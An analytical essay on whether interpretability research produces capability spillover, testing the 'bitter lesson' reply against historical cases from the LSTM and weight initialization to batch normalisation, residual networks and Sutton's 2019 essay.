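# The bitter lesson as a reply to the worry that interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities

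## The worry that interpretability speeds up AI, and the reply from the bitter lesson

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems. Researchers explain a network's behaviour by examining the numbers it acquired in training and the numbers it computes while processing an input. Much of the recent work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as finding the mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Many people do this work for safety, because examining a network's inner workings might reveal deception or dangerous tendencies that its answers do not.

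A researcher who can see how a network works may also see how to improve it, and any laboratory can use a published finding, including those with little interest in safety. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe three ways this could happen. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might produce a better design. A finding might give somebody else the idea for one. And interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development, since an engineer who can check directly whether a network has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner. Hobbhahn and Chan add that most people who work on machine learning either want more capable systems or have incentives to build them, and that nobody can take back an insight once it is on the internet. The essay *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares the field to the space race, whose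 rockets used much the same technology as missiles, and suggests that AI companies will use interpretability to find and fix inefficient computation in their models.

A capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how efficiently they do it, that results from research done for safety or science. One reply to the worry is that interpretability produces little spillover, because AI progress comes from computing power, data and general methods, and insight into models' internals contributes little. The reply is named after *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. The reply extends that argument to knowledge of what trained networks have learned.

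### Networks, compute and algorithmic progress

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights normally stay fixed when the network is in use. Training starts with random weights. The network makes a prediction, such as the next word in a text, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong it was. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent repeats this procedure over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes by hand the features, or patterns, that the network learns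 to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in image models, early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Gradient descent produces weights that work but doesn't explain why they work, and interpretability researchers try to find that explanation.

Most leading systems use a design called the transformer, whose distinctive part is attention. A transformer language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention layer scores every earlier token and mixes in information from those with the highest scores. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", this lets the activations at "it" take in information from "dog". The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts require a lot of computation.

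Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications. A common approximation is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Training a network with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less training compute. It is fast, but its rate is highly uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. According to the same article, "algorithmic" may be the wrong word, because better training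 data may account for most of the gain.

Researchers compare methods using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If the old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 5 × 10²¹, the gain is 2. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) used the measure to compare changes as different as better prompts and access to a web browser. In principle, it could also measure improvements that come from interpretability research.

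The factor can vary with the amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as a function f(C), such that training with the new method on C/f(C) units of compute matches training with the old method on C units. The gain is scale-dependent if f(C) rises with C. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. The transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTMs at a lenient performance target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one.

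### The reply in premises

Written out as an argument, the reply runs as follows.

1. Most gains in AI capability come from more compute, more data, and methods that scale, meaning methods that keep paying off as compute and data grow.
2. Developers find the remaining gains mostly by empirical search: they try many variants and keep what scores better, with or without an explanation.
3. Interpretability supplies understanding, which is neither of these.
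4. So the capability spillover to expect from interpretability is small.

There is direct statistical evidence for the first premise. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The training compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field made a given amount of compute 7.5 times as effective. The result rests mainly on one benchmark, though the pattern was similar on a mathematics test. It also applies only to the best models, since compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809.

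A run of frontier advances made with roughly constant compute and data would count against the premise. Recent evidence is harder to interpret than older evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training done after the main run and from extra compute at the time of use, and Epoch AI notes that existing estimates of progress do not fully capture the gains from this later training. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. This would count against the premise if it mentioned only compute, but the version above also includes data, so it still stands.

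The first premise holds up partly because it is broad. "Methods that scale" includes the transformer, and the premise does not specify how such methods are invented. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the large majority of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct to two changes: the move from LSTMs to transformers and a correction to the balance between network size and training data. If either change had come from studying network internals, the first premise would still be true but the conclusion would be false. The reply therefore needs its second premise to cover the discovery of scalable methods as well as the remaining improvements, which is more than its wording suggests.

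The historical record of how developers find improvements is patchier than the benchmark data. Hobbhahn and Chan judge that most past advances came from a mixture of high-level insights and trial and error, without detailed understanding of networks. The correction to the balance between network size and training data fits that description. Developers who followed an early set of scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from compute, would have put too little of any extra compute into data. Later work counted all of a network's weights and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers could find this by training networks and measuring the loss, without knowing what any weight was doing.

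Spending patterns weakly support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. That budget could fund a great deal of search, but the total doesn't show why researchers chose one experiment over another. Evidence against the second premise would have to come from specific cases in which someone inspected weights or activations, identified a fault or a mechanism, derived a change from it, and saw the change hold up in large systems. A handful of such cases would weaken the premise, and it would fail if the changes with the largest compute-equivalent gains were found this way.

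The third premise, which treats understanding and search as separate activities, is the most open to objection. If a tool lets an engineer learn from one training run what would otherwise take ten, understanding has become an input to search. The cleanest test would be to give two teams the same goal and compute, give only one of them interpretability tools, and compare what they build. A training method that used readings of a network's activations as its signal would also count against the premise if it kept working at scale, because understanding would then be part of a scalable method. In support of the premise, Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable.

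Someone can accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion. The premises are about most gains, but the conclusion is about the expected size of the gains, which depends heavily on rare large ones. Suppose that ninety-nine interpretability findings in a hundred change nothing and the hundredth cuts training compute tenfold. Almost every case would support the reply, yet the one exception would equal about a year of algorithmic progress, by Epoch AI's best guess. Hobbhahn and Chan think a gain of roughly that size is conceivable if researchers come to understand superposition, the way networks seem to pack more concepts into their activations than they have neurons. A commenter on the post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* believes that the bitter lesson defeats nearly all attempts to build extra structure into networks, but also concedes that one advance inspired by interpretability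 could have a very large effect. A challenge to the final step therefore depends much more on the size of the biggest gains than on the number of gains.

### New capabilities and cheaper ones

Frontier-advancing spillover lets the most capable systems do something no system could do before. Cost-reducing spillover reduces the compute, memory or money needed for an existing capability.

The argument's conclusion could hold for capability or for efficiency without holding for both. In data from Mertens and colleagues, technique matters far more below the frontier than at it. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two in an economic model of AI systems that do AI research. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform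 at all, and efficiency as the output per unit of compute on tasks it already performs. In the model, progress can keep accelerating on fixed compute and fixed human labour only if both improve fast enough, and neither can substitute for the other.

Cheaper training creates a risk even if no system becomes more capable. Governments might restrain dangerous training by monitoring large computing clusters, but *The Closing Window* points out that as the compute required falls, developers could train the same models on small, unmonitored clusters. A company can also put what it saves into a larger training run, so the two kinds of spillover are not fully separate.

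### A thin record and a forecast

The reply requires a forecast that interpretability will not help capabilities, which is a different claim from saying that it has not helped so far. Hobbhahn and Chan accept a fairly strong form of the historical claim. Apart from two papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability work had been a core motivation, they think the study of particular networks has produced very few gains that would not have come anyway.

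Hobbhahn and Chan do not infer that spillover into capabilities will stay small because it has been small so far. Understanding may have little to offer engineers however good it gets, in which case spillover would stay low as the tools improve. Or interpretability may have lagged too far behind the leading systems to be useful to anyone, in which case spillover would rise as the tools improve. Hobbhahn and Chan lean towards the second explanation, and expect the field's usefulness for capabilities to grow roughly in proportion to its usefulness for safety. If they are right, someone who hopes that interpretability will one day make advanced AI safe cannot also assume that spillover will remain small.

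The record is easier to compile for some kinds of influence than for others. A contribution is direct when a finding leads to an identifiable change in how developers build or train a network. Anyone with enough compute can measure the compute-equivalent gain by training the network with and without the change. The counterfactual contribution, the part of the advance that would have come later or not at all without the research, remains uncertain.

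Diffuse influence works through researchers' intuitions. An engineer who has read how networks store features may form better hunches about which variants to try first, and the resulting paper may never mention where the hunches came from. Experiments can't isolate this influence, because researchers can't repeat a year's work without an idea the way they can retrain a network without one of its components. Citations are a poor substitute, because authors leave out what they absorbed long ago and sometimes cite a well-known finding that played no part in their work. This difficulty matters most for the second premise, because what looks like blind trial and error may have begun with a shortlist informed by such reading, and the published results would look the same either way.

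## Inspecting gradients and activations to fix training, 1991 to 2015

Between 1991 and 2015, several researchers traced a training failure to the gradients or activations inside a network, and published both how they found the problem and a remedy that other developers used for years. Their work is the best historical evidence against the reply's second premise, that developers find improvements mostly by trying variants and keeping what scores better. It counts as interpretability in the broad sense, but most of it is about how signals travel through a network during training rather than what the network has learned.

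### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activations from each step into the next, so an early input can in principle influence a much later output. Around 1990, such networks usually failed to learn tasks in which a later output depended on a much earlier input. Hochreiter (1991) worked out why in a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* ("Investigations of dynamic neural networks").

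To adjust a weight that acted 100 steps before an error appeared, the training program has to trace the error back through all 100 steps. At each step it multiplies by two numbers. One is the weight w of the connection. The other is the slope f′ of the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output. Along a single path of q steps, the error signal therefore shrinks or grows by the factor

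f′₁w₁ × f′₂w₂ × … × f′_q w_q

The product shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if every term f′w is smaller than 1 in size, and grows exponentially if every term is larger than 1. Hochreiter had also seen runaway growth when he held part of a network fixed. Other weights often grew until the computer could no longer represent them, and lowering the learning rate only delayed the overflow.

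The usual activation function at the time was the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope never exceeds 0.25, so with a weight of 1, the signal shrinks to at most a quarter of its size at each step. Less than a millionth of it remains after ten steps, and less than 10⁻⁶⁰ after 100. The early weight then gets no usable correction, although the network can still learn short-range patterns.

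*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explained why two obvious remedies for vanishing gradients fail. Larger weights push the sigmoid towards its flat ends, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate amplifies short-range and long-range signals equally, so the long-range signal stays just as faint relative to the short-range one.

A real network has many paths from a late error back to an early weight, and their contributions add up. Hochreiter used algebra to estimate the total for randomly chosen weights, and the only observation he relied on was the range of activations in his experiments. They mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, which gave an average slope of 0.22. His training runs started with weights of average size 0.1, so each step multiplied the signal on one path by about 0.022. In a network of 16 units, every extra step also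 multiplies the number of paths by 16, but their contributions have random signs and largely cancel. On these assumptions, the total shrinks to about 9% of its size at each step.

The same algebra suggested a fix, because a unit connected to itself passes the error signal back unchanged if f′w equals exactly 1. This requires a linear activation function. In the simplest version, the unit outputs its input unchanged and has a self-connection of weight 1. The unit then keeps its value from one step to the next, and the error signal can travel back through it over any number of steps without loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this the constant error carousel, and it is the core of the LSTM (long short-term memory).

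Such a unit is hard to use by itself. The same incoming weight has to let relevant inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out, and the same outgoing weight has to release the stored value at some times and withhold it at others. The LSTM therefore adds gates, which are units that learn to output a number between 0 and 1. An input gate multiplies what enters the memory, and an output gate multiplies what leaves it. Hochreiter's thesis already contained the linear unit with a self-connection of 1.0 and early versions of both gates. He tested the linear unit, with an input gate and extra inputs that encoded the time step, on sequences in which the first symbol determined an output 100 steps later. The correct outputs were 0 and 1, and in 29 of 30 runs the largest error fell to 0.32 or less.

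In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber more systematically compared the LSTM with recurrent networks trained by the two standard methods. In one task, the network read one of two symbols, then a fixed series of distractors, and had to reproduce the first symbol at the end. With a delay of 100 steps, the standard methods failed in every trial, even after five million sequences, while the LSTM succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences on average. The LSTM also solved a version with random distractors and delays of at least 1,000 steps, whereas the standard methods failed with delays of only ten steps.

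In the same paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested random guessing, which meant repeatedly drawing all of a network's weights at random until it classified the training sequences correctly. Guessing solved many published benchmark problems faster than the learning algorithms other researchers had proposed for them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy, and designed most of their own tasks to need too many weights, or too much precision, for guessing to work. Some of their other choices were close to guesswork, and they described the sizes of their LSTM networks as fairly arbitrary. But the self-connection, which mattered most for long delays, came from the analysis.

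Without Hochreiter, the diagnosis would probably have arrived a few years later, because Bengio and colleagues published a very similar analysis in 1994. It is harder to estimate how much later the LSTM would have arrived. Compute also affected when the discovery became useful. Hochreiter's test runs took up to a week on workstations, and he could not make all the comparisons he wanted. The LSTM with a 100-step delay had about 10,000 weights. Developers adopted the design for large commercial speech recognition and translation systems only in the 2010s, when they had far more data and faster hardware.

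A defender of the bitter-lesson reply can point to that wait of nearly two decades, but extra compute would have done little for the older recurrent networks on tasks with long delays. A thousand times more training does not make up for a signal that has shrunk by a factor of 10⁶⁰. The LSTM remained a leading design for text until the transformer replaced it. The transformer's measured advantage grew with scale. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and one reason they gave for using attention was that it shortens the path signals travel between distant words.

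### Signal variance in deep networks

The same multiplication occurs in a network without recurrence, from layer to layer instead of from step to step. Before 2006, researchers rarely succeeded in training networks with many layers. They then found that it helped to first train each layer on unlabelled data, a procedure called unsupervised pre-training. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, investigated why training worked poorly without it.

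They trained networks to classify images, using one to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1,000 units each. The images came from three fixed collections and an unlimited supply of synthetic pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. During training, they recorded every layer's activations for the same 300 test images and plotted the average and spread for each layer. They also plotted the distribution of gradients in each layer, at the start of training and as it went on.

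In networks with sigmoid units, the plots showed that activations in the last hidden layer fell almost to zero early in training. The sigmoid curve is nearly flat where its output is close to zero, so very little error signal could pass back to the layers below. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. Glorot and Bengio suggested that this happens because the lower layers compute nothing useful at first, so training reduces their effect on the output by pushing the last hidden layer's activations towards zero. Tanh units, whose S-shaped curve runs from −1 to 1, avoided this problem because the curve is steepest at zero. However, their layers reached the flat ends of the curve one after another, from the bottom up, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why.

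Their best-known result concerns the size of the random weights at the start of training. They described the size of a signal by its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. Suppose a layer has n_in inputs and n_out outputs, and the activations are small enough for each unit to behave like a straight line with slope 1. Each output is then a sum of n_in products, one for each input and its weight. When the weights are independent and average zero, the variances of the products add up:

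Var(output) = n_in × Var(W) × Var(input)

The signal keeps its size on the way up if Var(W) = 1/n_in. On the way back down, each unit collects error signals from n_out units, so the gradient keeps its size if Var(W) = 1/n_out. Both conditions hold only when the layers have equal width. As a compromise, Glorot and Bengio proposed

Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, this gives a weight variance of about 0.0013. The variance of the activations then grows by a third on the forward pass, and the variance of the gradients shrinks by a third on the backward pass, which is much less harmful than a large error in one direction.

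The common rule at the time drew each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. A uniform draw between −a and a has variance a²/3, so the weights had variance 1/(3n), and each layer multiplied the variance of the signal by n × 1/(3n) = 1/3. Ten layers would leave (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.00002, of the original variance. The typical size of the signal is the square root of the variance, so it would fall to about 0.4% of its original value. The new rule draws weights between −√6/√(n_in + n_out) and √6/√(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. For layers of 1,000 units, this widens the range from about ±0.032 to ±0.055, which makes the starting weights about 1.7 times larger and adds no computation to training.

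The calculation also explained a plot that had surprised them. Under the old rule, the error signal shrank as it moved down the network, yet the weight gradients were about the same size in every layer. A weight's gradient is the activation below it multiplied by the error signal above it. Activations shrink on the way up and error signals shrink on the way down, so their product shrinks by the same total amount in every layer, and all layers learn equally slowly at the start of training.

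Real units are nonlinear, so Glorot and Bengio also measured the effect. On average, each layer passed on around 80% of the signal with the new rule and 50% with the old one. If those rates held over ten layers, the new rule would preserve about 11% of the signal and the old one about 0.1%.

The new rule's effect on final performance depended heavily on the task. In tanh networks with five hidden layers, it cut the error on the synthetic shapes from 27.2% to 15.6%, on small colour photographs from 55.9% to 52.9%, and on handwritten digits from 1.76% to 1.64%. Networks with a different activation function, softsign, reached 16.3% error on the shapes with the old starting weights. Somebody could therefore have got most of the benefit on that task by trying several activation functions, without calculating anything. However, other researchers could redo the calculation for new designs.

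A follow-up, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot and colleagues, 2011), found that networks of rectifiers reached their best performance without unsupervised pre-training when they had plenty of labelled data. A rectifier passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. That roughly halves the strength of the signal, so *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) doubled the variance of the weights to 2/n_in. A 30-layer network, deeper than any Glorot and Bengio had tried, started learning under this rule and stalled under Glorot and Bengio's, as the analysis of signal sizes had predicted.

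### Looking at AlexNet's filters

Zeiler and Fergus came much closer to what people now call interpretability. AlexNet, a network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, had won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Entrants trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories and were scored mainly on top-5 error, the share of images whose correct category was not among the network's five best guesses. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that without understanding how such networks work, people could improve them only by trial and error, and they wanted to find AlexNet's faults by inspecting the network.

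AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each early layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The results for one filter form a feature map. The stride is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. Some layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of the map.

Zeiler and Fergus ran these operations backwards with a deconvnet. They showed the trained network an image, chose one activation in one layer, and set every other activation in that layer to zero. To undo the pooling, they put each value back in the recorded position of its maximum. They then set negative values to zero and applied the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to approximate the activity in the layer below. Repeating these steps down to the pixels produced a picture of the pattern that had caused the activation.

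The pictures showed corners and patches of colour in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. One feature map responded to grass in the background of images whose main subjects had little in common. To check the pictures, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square. Activity in a feature map dropped sharply when the square hid the region that the deconvnet had picked out, so the pictures matched what the network was responding to. But each picture traced only one activation and could not show how activations in a layer worked together.

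In AlexNet's first two layers, Zeiler and Fergus found several problems:

- The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between.
- The second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a system samples an image too sparsely. They blamed the first layer's stride of 4.
- Some first-layer features were "dead", meaning that they picked up nothing useful.

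Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new network had more distinctive first-layer filters, fewer dead ones, and no visible aliasing in the second layer. They also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated, so they scaled down any filter whose magnitude passed a fixed limit.

The new design made fewer mistakes. The table gives top-5 errors on the 50,000 validation images, from the experiments of Zeiler and Fergus.

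| Network | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it | 18.1% |
| Their changed design | 16.5% |
| Changed design with wider middle layers | 16.0% |
| Five networks of the changed design, combined | 15.3% |
| The same five plus one with wider middle layers | 14.7% |

The drop from 18.1% to 16.5%, about 800 of the 50,000 images, is the gain that could be attributed to the visualisations, but some of it may have other causes. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split AlexNet across two graphics cards and left out some connections between the halves. Zeiler and Fergus restored those connections, and they did not test each change separately. The smaller stride also meant that the first layer applied its filters at four times as many positions. Each 7×7 filter needs only about 40% as many multiplications as an 11×11 one, so the computation in that layer rose by around 60%, which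 may account for part of the improvement.

Part of the diagnosis also didn't require the deconvnet. First-layer filters operate directly on pixels, so researchers could display them as small images, and they commonly did. Those images were enough to show the gap in mid-sized patterns and the dead filters. Only the aliasing in the second layer required the deconvnet.

A plain search could have found the same settings with more computation. Zeiler and Fergus needed about 12 days to train one network on one graphics card. Trying four filter sizes with four strides would have taken 16 runs, or about 190 days on one card. For a university group in 2013, looking at the filters probably saved months. A laboratory with 100 of these cards could have finished the search in under two weeks.

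Other methods soon produced larger gains. In the conference version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus listed a test error of 14.8% for their own best combination and 13.5% for Howard, who had relied on altered copies of the training images. Clarifai, a company Zeiler had founded, won the 2013 competition with 11.7%. The visualisations may have influenced that entry, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from them.

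In 2014, less than a year after the first version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper, two much deeper networks again cut the error by nearly half. GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, reached 6.7%, and the VGG networks of Simonyan and Zisserman, with up to 19, reached 7.3%. VGG used even smaller filters than Zeiler and Fergus had, 3×3 with a stride of 1 throughout, but its main contribution was depth. GoogLeNet kept Zeiler and Fergus's settings for the first layer, 7×7 filters with a stride of 2. Simonyan and Zisserman at first had to train a shallower network and use its weights to initialize the deeper ones. They later found that they could skip this step if they set the initial weights by Glorot and Bengio's procedure.

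Zeiler and Fergus also had evidence that depth helps, though it came from removing layers and retraining. When they removed two middle layers from AlexNet, the error rose from 18.1% to 22.1%. Removing the two large layers near the output instead raised it to 22.4%, and removing all four raised it to 50.1%.

### Batch normalisation and its disputed explanation

Good starting weights give signals a suitable size, but training then changes the weights. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) added a step to the network that corrects the signals throughout training. The program handles images in small groups called batches. For each unit, batch normalisation computes the average and spread of the unit's values over the batch, then subtracts the average from each value and divides by the spread. Values of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then multiplies the result by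 one learned number and adds another, so it can use a different scale where that helps.

Ioffe and Szegedy explained batch normalisation as a way to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. Each time training changes an early layer, it also changes the distribution of inputs to every later layer, so the later layers have to keep adapting. They plotted the inputs to a unit in a small network, which drifted during training but were steadier with normalisation. In an image classifier based on GoogLeNet, normalisation alone cut the training steps needed to reach the original accuracy by a little more than half. Combined with a higher learning rate and some other adjustments, it cut them by a factor of 14. Normalisation also made it possible to train a version with sigmoid units, which never did better than chance without it.

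Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise to the signals just after normalisation and changed the noise's average and spread at every training step, which brought back the kind of instability the method was supposed to remove. The network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one without it. They proposed that the method works by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, so that each gradient stays reliable over a longer distance and training can take bigger steps.

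By 2018, developers had used batch normalisation successfully for three years with an explanation that was probably wrong. This supports the wording of the second premise, which allows for improvements that developers keep with or without an explanation. But the invention was not a blind trial, because Ioffe and Szegedy targeted the average and spread of activations after earlier researchers had linked those quantities to training failures. They knew what to control, even if they misunderstood why controlling it helped.

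### Residual connections

By 2015, better starting weights and batch normalisation had made it possible to train networks with dozens of layers, but another fault appeared. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary networks of 20 and 56 layers on a set of small photographs. The deeper network had higher error on the training images as well as the test images.

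Memorisation could not explain the 56-layer network's high training error, because a network that has memorised its training data does well on that data and badly on new data. The 56-layer network could in principle have matched the 20-layer one by copying its layers and making the other 36 pass their input through unchanged. A solution at least that good therefore existed, but gradient descent failed to find it.

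Kaiming He and colleagues therefore designed networks whose layers pass their input through by default. In a residual network, a block of layers computes a change F(x) and adds it to its input, so the output is x + F(x). If a block's input needs no change, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers had raised the share of images that ordinary networks got wrong on their first guess from 27.9% to 28.5%. With residual connections, the same increase lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0%. A combination of residual networks, some with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.6%.

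A plot of training error against depth was enough to reveal the fault, without examining any activations. Kaiming He and colleagues did inspect the gradients, and found them healthy in the ordinary networks, which had batch normalisation. They concluded that vanishing gradients, the main suspected cause, were unlikely to be responsible, but the inspection did not show them how to fix the fault.

The residual network still resembles the LSTM. Its sum x + F(x) gives the error signal a route back on which the multiplier is exactly 1, as the constant error carousel does across time steps. Earlier in 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber had trained very deep "highway networks" with gated shortcuts inspired by the LSTM. Kaiming He and colleagues discussed these as concurrent work, and their own shortcuts had no gates. The idea of an unobstructed path was therefore already known, and some of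 it went back to Hochreiter's analysis. The published experiments don't show how much the idea influenced the residual design.

### Signal statistics and learned features

The inspections with the largest and longest-lasting effects measured simple quantities, such as the size of a gradient, the variance of an activation, and the share of units on the flat part of their activation function. None of these depends on whether the network classifies dogs or predicts words. The central calculations of Hochreiter and of Glorot and Bengio describe networks with random weights, which have not learned anything yet. They explained how training works without requiring anyone to know what a trained network represents.

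Only Zeiler and Fergus examined learned features in detail, and their improvement was the smallest and was surpassed most quickly. Their useful findings were mostly about signal quality, since aliasing and dead filters are defects in how the first layers sample an image. None of their design changes came from learning that one map responded to grass or another to dog faces. They came closest to using the higher layers when they observed that features there took 40 to 50 passes through the data to develop and concluded that a network should train until it stops improving, advice that an ordinary error curve also supports.

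Simple statistics were valuable because they exposed problems that extra compute did little to solve. Before the LSTM, training longer did little for long-range memory, and before residual connections, adding layers could make a network worse. Removing such an obstacle makes additional compute useful, so the gain can keep growing long after the original experiment. The 2017 transformer had a residual connection and a form of normalisation around each of its main components, and its successors in today's language models have kept both.

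These inventions are consistent with the first premise of the reply, because they are methods that scale, but they weaken the second. The LSTM and the rules for setting starting weights each came from an internal measurement or calculation that identified a fault, and both changes held up in much larger systems. A defender could answer that "interpretability" in the reply means the study of learned features, and the record up to 2015 supports that narrower claim. But the narrower claim does not address the worry about research that measures activations and gradients for other reasons, and such measurements later helped developers diagnose problems in large language models.

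The researchers in these historical cases also had a different motive from safety researchers. Hochreiter wanted networks that could remember, and Glorot and Bengio hoped to help design better algorithms. They looked for obstacles to training and then removed them. A safety researcher who looks for signs of deception in a finished model collects different measurements and usually has no training failure to explain. The successes before 2015 are therefore good evidence that inspection can improve AI systems when researchers are trying to improve them, but much weaker evidence that it will do so by accident.

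## What Sutton's 2019 essay says, and whether it covers the study of trained networks

Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, published *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March 2019. The essay is short and contains no measurements. He uses the history of four fields to argue that AI researchers keep making the mistake of putting their own knowledge of a task into their programs. Interpretability researchers mostly try to get knowledge out of a program that has already learned, so it isn't obvious that the lesson applies to them.

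### Four observations and the price of compute

Sutton bases the lesson on four observations about 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, it stops paying off and can even hold back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

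Sutton uses "search" to mean having a program examine a huge number of possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves. This is different from the empirical search in the reply's second premise.

Sutton's first case is chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive, deep search on special hardware. Most computer chess researchers had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and he judges that this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. It also mattered that Go programs learned to estimate how good a position was by playing against themselves.

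In the 1970s, DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate statistically which words produced a recording. The statistical methods needed much more computation, and they won. In computer vision, early researchers had programs look for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Sutton writes that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and perform much better.

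Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so far more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Researchers usually work as if the amount available to them were constant, in which case expert knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. Suppose that the price of compute halves every two years, and that a team's chess knowledge improves its program as much as eight times the compute would. A rival with a constant budget and a program that lacks this knowledge will match the team's present performance in six years, when the same money buys eight times the compute.

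However, the team can buy more compute too. If its program used the extra compute equally well, it would keep its eightfold advantage indefinitely. Falling prices alone therefore don't establish Sutton's conclusion. He also needs the third observation, that built-in knowledge interferes with methods that exploit compute. He concedes that using human knowledge and exploiting compute "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to, because researchers have limited time and become psychologically committed to one approach, and because human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

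Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested non-expert outsider, questions the chess example in his notes on the essay. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook with a pawn in its way about half the credit for an open line if the pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. They based many others on expert analysis of games that earlier versions lost. Nielsen therefore regards Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge.

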